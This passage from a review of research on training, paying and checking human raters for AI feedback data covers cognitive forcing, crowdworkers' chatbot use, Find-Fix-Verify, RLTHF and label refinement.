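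In a second experiment, with 954 new workers, Doroudi and colleagues tried to make checking more instructive by choosing which solutions people checked. In the first experiment, workers who had checked longer solutions tended to do better later (a correlation of 0.46), and whether the solutions were correct made no clear difference. So the researchers gave one group a short solution followed by one of at least 800 characters. That group later scored 59%, the same as workers who read expert solutions, while workers who checked randomly chosen solutions scored 57%. The two-point difference is small enough to be due to chance.

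The researchers also looked at 34 workers who had checked a medium-length solution and then a very long one. These workers scored 69%, so the researchers concluded that checking peers' work can be even better than reading expert examples. The evidence is thin because the group was small, the researchers defined it after running the experiment, and people who finish checking a very long solution may be unusually diligent.

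If checking does teach people, approval and marking tasks would give workers some training without a separate training step. But the test measured how well workers searched, so it doesn't show whether they got better at checking. Someone who reviews many paragraphs about the Eiffel Tower may learn to write a better one without getting better at noticing a wrong year.

A developer who trains raters on other raters' work has to select that work carefully. In *Not Everyone Writes Good Examples but Good Examples Can Come from Anywhere* (Doroudi, Kamar and Brunskill, 2019), workers wrote reviews comparing similar products. Seeing one or two randomly chosen reviews by other workers made no significant difference to their later reviews. Seeing high-quality reviews helped on a closely related task, although some of these seemed to help more than others.

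### Self-assessment and feedback

In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues (2012) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1.50 to review six products they owned. One group only wrote the reviews. Another assessed each review against a checklist after writing it, and a third received an expert's assessment on the same checklist, with comments. The expert, who didn't know which group each worker was in, rated all the reviews from 1 to 9.

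The first drafts of reviews had an average rating of 6.35 in the self-assessment group, 6.01 in the group with expert feedback and 5.69 in the group with neither. These averages don't include any improvement from revision. Ratings rose by about 0.25 points with each successive review in the self-assessment group, but stayed flat in the group without any assessment.

The analysis includes only 20 of the 67 workers who assessed themselves, compared with 49 of the 67 who wrote without assessment. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that assessment may have driven away poor workers as well as helping the rest. The rise from one review to the next is better evidence of learning because it compares each worker's reviews with their own earlier ones, but workers who weren't improving may have been more likely to quit. Other crowdworkers' ratings of the reviews did not differ significantly between the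 groups.

The self-assessors gave their own reviews an average score of 7.9, while the expert gave the same reviews 6.1. A checklist may therefore improve people's work even when the scores they give themselves are unreliable. Workers with expert feedback revised 56% of their reviews and self-assessors revised 25%, but the quality of revised reviews didn't improve significantly more in one group than in the other, so the amount of editing was a poor guide to its value, as it was with repairs.

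For factual tasks, the source of the feedback matters a lot. Mamykina and colleagues had 240 workers identify the main nutrients in each ingredient of pictured meals. Each worker assessed five meals without feedback, then ten with their group's feedback, then five more without.

| Feedback on the middle ten meals | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −0.6 |
| A dietitian's answers with explanations | +7.5 |
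| Other workers' majority verdict on the answer | −0.2 |
| The same, with the share of workers who agreed | −0.4 |
| The most popular answer among other workers | +1.6 |
| The full spread of other workers' answers | +3.0 |

Expert feedback clearly helped. The evidence that seeing the full spread of answers helped is weaker, since the p-value of 0.02 would not be significant after a strict correction for six comparisons. The other changes could easily be due to chance.

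Peer verdicts probably failed because so many were wrong. The majority was right 81% of the time overall but only 63% about nuts. Seeing the spread of answers may have helped because workers' mistakes were mostly missed nutrients, which other people's answers could remind them to include. The spread would be less useful where most people share a false belief. If most raters thought the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, showing everyone their answers would spread the error.

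### Goals that changed only the feeling of learning

Workers in all of Mamykina and colleagues' feedback groups felt they had learned more than the control group did, including those whose accuracy hadn't improved. Rechkemmer and Yin (2020), in *Motivating Novice Crowd Workers through Goal Setting*, found a similar gap between perceived and actual learning. They gave 659 workers nutrition lessons, followed by up to ten optional practice questions with explanations. Some workers had a goal for their test score, what they would learn or how much they would practise. Either the workers or the researchers set these goals. A control group had no goal.

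The type of goal affected how much workers felt they had learned, and those with learning goals gave the highest ratings. But the type of goal had no significant effect on how much workers improved between the tests before and after the lessons, or on their accuracy two days and a week later. Among workers who were especially keen to learn, it did affect improvement on the immediate test, but made no significant difference at either follow-up.

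The results on practice goals are the most relevant to repair tasks. Workers told to complete at least nine practice questions practised more than anyone else but seemed to gain less from it. Among workers who completed all ten, those with this goal improved by 1.01 questions out of 12, compared with 1.22 for those without a goal. Two days later they answered 8.85 questions correctly, compared with 9.34. This suggests that requiring raters to edit can fail to produce the careful thought that editing is supposed to bring. It doesn't prove that compulsion made the practice less useful, because people who practise by choice may be more motivated.

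### Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before accepting a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with 199 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a pictured meal and replace it with a similar one that had less. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of which were wrong.

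One forcing design had workers answer first and then let them revise after seeing the suggestion. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they asked. Workers relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But they still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone.

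Workers gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed demanding mental work. Too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing.

Forcing people to answer first may improve their decisions without teaching them anything. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a certain nutrient. Each underlying fact, such as avocados being high in fat, came up in one question before any help, one with help and one afterwards. The table shows the average improvement over the first question as a share of the largest improvement possible. Figures in brackets are for questions where people received no help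 and learned only whether their answer was right.

| Help from the simulated AI | Improvement while helped | Improvement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.19) |
| The same, but only after the person had answered | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.16) |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.14) |

All three kinds of help improved people's decisions, but people learned only from the explanation without a recommendation, which required them to work out which meal it favoured. When people answered first, their initial answers were no better, and the improvement came from switching to the AI's answer. People who answered unaided and then read an explanation learned about as much as those who received only the AI's explanation beforehand.

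Each row comes from a separate experiment. Most participants in the first two were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were Mechanical Turk workers, so comparisons between rows need some caution, although Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with volunteers and reached the same conclusions. A bigger limitation is that the AI was always right. Participants could do well by accepting its recommendations without thinking, so the study can't show whether explanations alone would protect people from bad advice.

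A developer could adapt this design by showing raters a passage about the 1889 world's fair next to the Eiffel Tower paragraph, without saying whether the paragraph is correct. Raters would then have to compare the two. This might avoid some of the anchoring that comes with suggested marks, but they would still need to read the passage.

### Attention, judgement and time

It is hard to tell whether a task makes people think more. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, say that there is no simple way to measure this when people make decisions with a machine's help, and propose developing a questionnaire. Self-reports are weak evidence of how much people think, because people often misjudge their own learning.

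In Doroudi and colleagues' first experiment, workers who had read or checked solutions spent over a minute longer on each test question than untrained workers, while those who had solved extra questions spent over a minute and a half less. Early items can therefore change how much effort people make later, but here the extra effort followed reading and checking rather than producing answers. Time is an imperfect measure of effort, though, since workers may have taken longer partly because the expert solutions encouraged them to write more.

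The evidence that more thought improves judgement is mixed. Cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but Beck and colleagues' workers became no more accurate when they had to supply corrections. This may be because only workers who objected to a suggestion had to do extra work. When cognitive forcing makes everyone answer before seeing a suggestion, disagreeing with the suggestion takes little more effort than agreeing.

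Better judgement may also take more time than it is worth. Doroudi and colleagues' figures imply that untrained workers produced about 3.5 correct answers per hour on the test questions, and workers who had read expert solutions produced about 3.8. The trained workers' accuracy was 27% higher, but they produced only about 10% more correct answers per hour. Workers who had solved extra questions were faster and produced about 4.9 per hour, though so many of their group had dropped out that this figure probably overstates the benefit of the training. A developer might prefer the faster workers if wrong labels can be filtered out cheaply, but would otherwise have more reason to pay for accuracy.

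### How each finding fares

| Finding | Evidence from online workers and volunteers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Examples help novices | Expert solutions improved web searches, and good peer examples improved product reviews | Supported |
| Practice helps when people get feedback | Large gains on nutrition facts, but poor results on web searches when workers could skip the explanation | Supported, if people use the feedback |
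| Committing to an answer first reduces overreliance | Workers relied less on wrong suggestions | Supported for present decisions, but not for learning |
| Working out an answer teaches more than being told it | Explanations taught more without a recommendation, but solving extra search questions had no clear benefit | Mixed |
| Studying faulty work is useful | Checking peers' solutions helped, with no clear difference between right and wrong ones | Promising |
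| People misjudge how much they have learned | Feedback and goals changed perceptions without always changing accuracy | Supported |
| Producing or recalling material improves memory | None of these experiments tested this separately | No support yet |
| Benefits last | Goals had no effect after two days or a week, and every group in that study had the same lessons | No support yet |

Workers may retain some of their training even though these experiments don't support lasting benefits. Rechkemmer and Yin trained every group, so they had no untrained workers for comparison at the follow-ups. The other experiments measured performance within a single session.

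None of these studies trained a reward model, so even the supported findings are untested for that purpose. Wu's flipped labels barely lowered a reward model's accuracy at first, so rater training that removed a few errors could easily appear to have no effect on the model. A useful test would randomly assign raters to read worked examples or receive no training, have both groups label the same outputs, and compare the labels and the resulting reward models. Repair and completion need their own tests, because an example that teaches someone to find an error may not teach them to fix it without over-editing.

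### Short stays, piece rates and expertise

Training takes time, so it is worthwhile only if workers stay long enough. Suppose a rater labels 60 items per hour and gets 75% right, and an hour of training raises their accuracy to 80% without slowing them down. The developer loses 45 correct labels during the training hour and gains three in each hour after it, so the rater must work 15 more hours to make up the loss. Dow and colleagues note that many crowdworkers spend only seconds or minutes on one employer's tasks before moving on.

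Crowdworker turnover can be low. When Rechkemmer and Yin invited their workers back for a short paid task, 88% returned after two days and 85% after a week. A developer could therefore train the same crowdworkers over several sessions, although returning for one short task is a much smaller commitment than labelling for weeks.

Piece rates also affect what workers have reason to learn. *Crowd Coach* (2018) notes that Mechanical Turk typically pays by the number of tasks completed, so better skills can raise workers' hourly pay by helping them finish faster. This rewards learning to work quickly, but a rater who stops to check a fact earns less per hour unless accuracy also affects pay. Rechkemmer and Yin deliberately kept pay independent of performance, and suggest that this may be one reason the goals they set for workers had so little effect. Other possible reasons they give are that crowd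 work is anonymous and that workers can easily switch tasks.

Experts may gain little from training examples that explain what they already know. However, Doroudi and colleagues cite research in which examples helped both novices and advanced students with legal cases, perhaps because such cases have less structure than typical school problems. Judging a long answer about medicine or law may be similarly unstructured, so examples could help expert raters too.

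Expert raters who stay for a long time are the most likely to benefit from active learning. A developer can spread the cost of training them over many labels and explain mistakes while the rater still has similar work to do. Experts also have more knowledge to draw on when they must answer before seeing a suggestion. Gajos and Mamykina think it plausible that experts making important decisions would engage more deeply than their participants did, but they didn't test this.

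Raters who rely on AI help throughout long service could also lose some of their skill. MIT News describes 2025 research in which doctors who used AI got worse at detecting cancer on their own. It also reports an MIT Media Lab study that followed 67 people for four weeks and found them 21% more accurate at detecting fake news when a chatbot helped them. High accuracy with help therefore doesn't show that someone is getting better at the task. A developer who gives expert raters suggested marks or verdicts should also have them label some outputs unaided, preferably ones with planted errors, to see whether their own judgement is improving.

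## Paying for, checking and combining the tasks

Piece rates, which pay crowdworkers a fixed sum per item, reward speed. Wu and colleagues paid a base rate of $1.50 per question, whether workers marked and repaired one answer or compared four, and added $0.30 when there were three or more passages to read. At the usual six minutes per question, this came to about $16.50 an hour. A worker who rushed through each question in one minute would have earned about $99 an hour until caught.

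Raters in a hurry take different shortcuts depending on the task. A rater comparing two answers can click at random. A rater repairing an answer can change a single word, or delete a doubtful sentence instead of checking it, much as early editors on Nvidia's HelpSteer3 project shortened answers. A rater completing an answer can paste in an ending from a chatbot. These shortcuts go further than satisficing, since the rater may not read the output at all.

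These shortcuts cause different problems. Random clicks weaken the training signal without pushing the model in any particular direction, while deletions push it towards shorter answers. A superficial edit leaves the real errors in a text that the developer then treats as corrected. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but a rater can still click at random and spend the rest of the hour on something else, so the developer needs checks however raters are paid.

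### Raters who use chatbots

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract in about 100 words, a task they expected to take four minutes. To detect chatbot use, they trained a classifier on summaries of the same abstracts, some written by people in an earlier study and some by ChatGPT. They estimated that a chatbot wrote 33% to 46% of the workers' summaries. They had only 46 summaries, so the true share could be well outside that range. The classifier labelled as human-written all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting, which is some evidence that it worked.

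A larger follow-up by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), found similar rates on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) gives a newer estimate from a survey about drones and privacy run on both platforms.

| Workers | Task | Estimated share using a language model |
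|---|---|---|
| 44 on Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summarise an abstract | 33–46% |
| 168 on Prolific, July 2023 | Summarise an abstract | 33–35% |
| 49 on Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | Answer a five-minute survey | 84% |
| 50 on Prolific, summer 2025 | Answer a five-minute survey | 8% |

These figures don't show a trend, because the 2025 study used a different task and relied on evidence of copying and pasting and on workers' own admissions instead of a classifier. The gap between the two platforms in 2025 is too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

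Precautions reduce workers' use of language models but don't eliminate it, and they evidently don't make unwilling workers do the task. The 2023 follow-up randomly assigned 720 workers to nine set-ups. The estimated rate of language model use was 27.6% with no precautions and 15.9% when the researchers asked workers directly not to use language models and showed the abstract as an image. Merely asking workers to use their own words had little effect. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

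Chatbot text isn't necessarily worse. In the follow-up, summaries classified as model-written kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for those classified as human-written, though they were also more like one another. But the developer pays far more for the text than it would cost to generate directly, and it contains no independent human knowledge. If a rater asks a chatbot to repair the Eiffel Tower paragraph and the chatbot also gives 1899, the error remains and a person appears to have approved it.

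Researchers often notice the problem without being able to prove it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen language-model use. Their most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. Speed may be a poor clue, since the suspected users in Xu and Malkin's surveys took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else. But 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, so differences between the platforms could explain the slower times.

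Some of the researchers surveyed thought crowdsourcing would remain more reliable for short texts and verification tasks, which would favour ranking and marking over completion. However, the experiments above measured only writing tasks and surveys. A rater can just as easily ask a chatbot which of two answers is better, and the resulting click contains no writing style that could reveal the chatbot's use.

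The problem extends beyond anonymous crowdworkers. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple contractors who helped improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

### Checking a ranking and checking a repair

Rankings are easy to check because a program can compare a rater's choice with a known answer. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) gave raters three pairs of answers with a known correct choice. In one pair, both answers described the effects of running 50 metres, but one claimed that breathing rate wouldn't change.

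Three check pairs can catch many careless raters, but someone clicking at random gets all three right one time in eight. If a developer uses ten pairs and requires at least eight correct choices, a random clicker passes about 5% of the time. A rater who is right on 90% of such pairs passes 93% of the time, but one who is right on 75% passes 53%. Check pairs should therefore be easy, or they will exclude many careful raters.

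Developers can also show a rater the same pair again with the order reversed. A rater who clicks at random will contradict their first choice half the time, and one who always picks the first answer will contradict it every time. Even careful raters sometimes contradict themselves on close pairs, so the repeated pairs should have a clear winner.

Repairs are harder to check than approvals or rankings. A program can compare the repaired text $y'$ with the original $y$ using little computation and flag unchanged answers, large deletions and complete rewrites, which may have come from a chatbot. But it can't distinguish a perfunctory edit from a valuable one by comparing the texts. For example, changing 1899 to 1889 or to 1898 replaces one digit either way, even if only one of them is correct.

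Developers can check raters' edits by planting errors in the text, because they then know what the rater should have changed. Some paragraphs should have no planted error, so that the developer can also count unnecessary edits. The planted errors should be about as hard to notice as the model's real ones. If they are easier, the developer will overestimate how many real errors raters catch.

A second rater can catch problems that nobody planned for. They should see $y$ and $y'$ in random order, without knowing which is the repair, and say which is better. If reading both versions takes three minutes, checking every six-minute repair adds 50% to the cost, while checking one in ten adds 5%. Completions need this check more than repairs do, because there may be no original ending to compare them with.

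Known-answer questions are less useful for writing tasks. Ye and colleagues asked people who were writing answers to count the letter R in "strawberry", work out a babysitter's pay and suggest a recipe. These questions catch inattentive writers, but someone who pastes everything into a current chatbot will pass all three.

### Find-Fix-Verify

Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010), in *Soylent*, split repair into three jobs. Soylent was an add-on for Microsoft Word that sent a user's text to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks like these were poor. Some workers did as little as possible, such as correcting one obvious spelling mistake, and others made changes that nobody had asked for. Their remedy, Find-Fix-Verify, works as follows:

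1. **Find:** About ten workers each mark at least one passage that needs work. The system keeps the passages that at least 20% of them marked.
2. **Fix:** Three to five workers each rewrite one of those passages. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only that passage.
3. **Verify:** Three to five new workers vote to remove rewrites that contain errors or change the meaning. Nobody judges their own rewrite.

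The first step stops lazy workers from choosing the easiest error to fix, and the second leaves little room for over-editing. In a proofreading test with 49 errors, the system found 33 and fixed 29 of those, while Word's grammar checker found 15. The last step was important because 28 of the 62 different corrections workers suggested were ungrammatical. When shortening text, the system cut paragraphs to between 78% and 90% of their original length, at an average cost of $1.41 per paragraph.

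These results come from small tests, and a grammar checker is a weak baseline. A comparison with one careful editor working for the same total time would better show whether the split is worthwhile. Still, the design addresses a problem that appeared in both Beck and colleagues' experiment and Nvidia's data, where people seemed less willing to report errors they would have to fix themselves.

Its main weakness for factual work is the 20% rule. If only one worker in ten knows that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, the system discards that worker's mark. A developer could instead keep any mark that comes with a source. Paying ten readers is also expensive when answers are long. If each needs 1.5 minutes, finding the errors takes 15 minutes of paid time before anyone fixes them.

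### What 100 rater hours can buy

The times Wu and colleagues report allow a rough comparison of costs. Marking and repairing one answer takes about six minutes, as does comparing four answers, while writing one answer takes about 15 minutes. At $16.50 an hour, 100 hours of work cost $1,650.

| Use of the 100 hours | Questions covered | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Mark and repair one answer per question | 1,000 | 1,000 marked and repaired answers |
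| Compare four answers per question | 1,000 | 6,000 comparisons |
| Write an answer | 400 | 400 demonstrations |
| Compare four answers, then repair the best | 571 | 3,429 comparisons and 571 repairs |

The last row assumes that repair takes 4.5 minutes once the rater has read the answer, but that figure is a guess. Meta used a two-answer version of this design for some of Llama 3's training data. The developer also can't use every comparison. Wu and colleagues dropped the pairs that their raters called a tie, about one in eight. At that rate, 6,000 comparisons would leave about 5,250.

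The choice changes if raters repair only the answers worth repairing. Suppose that 40% of answers are worth repairing and the rest are already good or so bad that someone should start again. A rater who repairs everything produces 1,000 repairs in 100 hours, but only 400 of them are useful. If the rater instead spends 1.5 minutes sorting each answer and another 4.5 minutes on those worth repairing, the average time per answer is

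$$1.5 + 0.4 \times 4.5 = 3.3 \text{ minutes}$$

The rater can then read about 1,818 answers and repair 727 of them, which is 82% more useful repairs for the same money. The developer also receives verdicts on the other 1,091.

Sorting helps less when most answers are worth repairing. At 90%, it would raise the number of useful repairs only from 900 to 973. The example also overstates the benefit, because good answers take less than six minutes to "repair" when there is nothing to change. Most of the time saved would therefore come from skipping hopeless answers.

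### Sending people the labels an AI probably got wrong

Software can do some of this sorting. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had a language model label every preference pair and then looked for its likely mistakes. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by how strongly its scores agree with them.
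3. Where the scores strongly contradict a label, a program reverses it. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
4. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels, which they count several times, and the AI labels that look most reliable. They then repeat the process.

Step 2 works because the reward model learns the patterns that most of the labels share, so a label that contradicts those patterns is more likely to be wrong. This requires the AI to be right most of the time. If the AI consistently makes the same mistake, the reward model will learn the mistake, and the wrong labels won't contradict what it learned.

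On a dataset of conversations, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% with GPT-4o alone to 89.6%. On summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less. The researchers also used the labels to train language models with DPO. The table shows how often another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred the trained models' outputs to those of a model without preference training.

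| Labels used for training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat full human labelling by only about two points, and the judge was a language model, so it is safer to conclude that the two did about equally well. Even so, RLTHF would save a lot of human work. If people can make 6,000 comparisons in 100 hours and only 6% of pairs need a human comparison, those hours could cover 100,000 pairs.

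The real saving would probably be smaller. Xu and colleagues took the human labels from existing datasets and collected no new ones for the doubtful pairs. People may take longer and make more mistakes on pairs that confuse an AI. The method also handles only comparisons, although a developer could ask raters to repair the better answer in each doubtful pair.

### Using comparisons to improve demonstrations

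The method that Ye and colleagues call iterative label refinement uses comparisons differently. Instead of training the model on preferences, the developer uses them to decide which human-written answers to replace:

1. People write answers to a set of prompts, and the developer splits these answers into two halves.
2. The developer trains one model on each half. Each model then answers the prompts from the half it hasn't seen.
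3. A rater compares each human answer with the model's answer.
4. Where the rater prefers the model's answer, it replaces the human one, up to a limit such as 15% of the dataset per round.
5. The developer trains a new model from scratch on the improved dataset and repeats the process.

Splitting the data matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in the answers it trained on. The comparisons matter too, since the model got worse when the researchers replaced answers without asking for a verdict.

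The main experiments used small language models in place of unreliable people, on tasks in mathematics, database code and following instructions safely. With these unreliable answers and comparisons, refinement improved the models more than DPO in all four set-ups. DPO barely helped and sometimes made the models worse. When both the answers and the comparisons were reliable, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary.

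The researchers then repeated the experiment with crowdworkers, and refinement again beat DPO. The crowdworkers wrote 1,000 answers, taking one to two minutes each, and made 1,000 comparisons per round, taking 30 to 60 seconds each. Two rounds of refinement would therefore take about 33 to 67 hours, including the writing. For over 20% of the prompts in each round, raters were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better. For example, one person had explained a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest that isn't on maps, and a rater replaced this with a correct explanation.

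People did these easy tasks in a hurry, so the result may not hold for tasks beyond a rater's ability. Ye and colleagues also tested only DPO, not training with a separate reward model. Still, the approach suits a developer who has already paid for mediocre demonstrations or repairs, because raters can improve the dataset without writing anything more.

### Updating a reward model from written feedback

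Some tasks need experts who have time to review only a few outputs. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to get more from each review by using the expert's reasons as well as the score. Their reward model was a language model that wrote an assessment before giving a score. They fine-tuned it to reproduce the expert's assessments and trained another model against its scores. After a few hundred steps, they collected assessments of the newest outputs, updated the reward model and continued training.

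They tested this on short stories written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and on plans for AI safety experiments written by Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained each model directly on the expert's scores for up to about 100,000 outputs, then measured how much of the resulting improvement their method achieved with fewer reviews.

| Method | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Putting guidance in the reward model's prompt | Up to 35% of the improvement with 50 times fewer reviews | About 35% with 30 times fewer |
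| Fine-tuning the reward model on written feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or all of it with 3 times fewer | All of it with 10 times fewer |

A reward model trained only on the expert's scores stopped being a useful guide within 200 training steps of each update. One trained only on the expert's written reasons did as well as one trained on both.

The biggest limitation is that the "expert" was a stronger language model. Human experts may write shorter feedback and disagree with each other more. The number of reviews was also still large. The fine-tuning set-up for stories that used the fewest reviews began with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. At six minutes each, the first 3,000 would take 300 hours, and reading a 1,000-word story and explaining its faults could easily take more than six minutes.

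Ye and Benton also tried choosing which outputs the expert should review, such as those on which the reward model's scores varied most. For the prompt-based method, this worked no better than choosing at random. RLTHF's targeting clearly helped, but it was used to find wrong labels among many thousands of pairs, whereas Ye and Benton picked a handful of examples from about 100 outputs. Targeting may therefore not help with every kind of feedback.

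### Choosing a task

Repair and marking suit local faults, such as a wrong year or a missing "not", because the rater can point to the problem and show the correct text with a small edit. Ranking suits faults that affect the whole output, such as a dull style or poor organisation, because fixing them would mean rewriting everything. When an early mistake spoils everything after it, as in a proof or a coding task, completing the output from the mistake onward is usually more sensible than repairing each consequence.

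Ranking is a good default for short answers, which raters can compare quickly. As outputs grow longer, raters spend more of their time reading, and marking becomes more worthwhile. When repairing an answer would take longer than writing a new one, the developer should ask for a demonstration instead.

Approval and rating suit decisions that need an absolute standard, such as which outputs to discard or send for repair, but they are not suited to finding rare errors.

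The rater's skill can override all of this. A rater who can tell which output is better but couldn't improve either should rank them. A rater who knows a date is wrong but doesn't know the right one should mark it, and the developer can send the marked passage to someone who knows the date or can look it up. If raters can neither find nor fix the faults in the time available, changing the task won't help, and the developer should spend the money on more time, better reference material or more expert raters.
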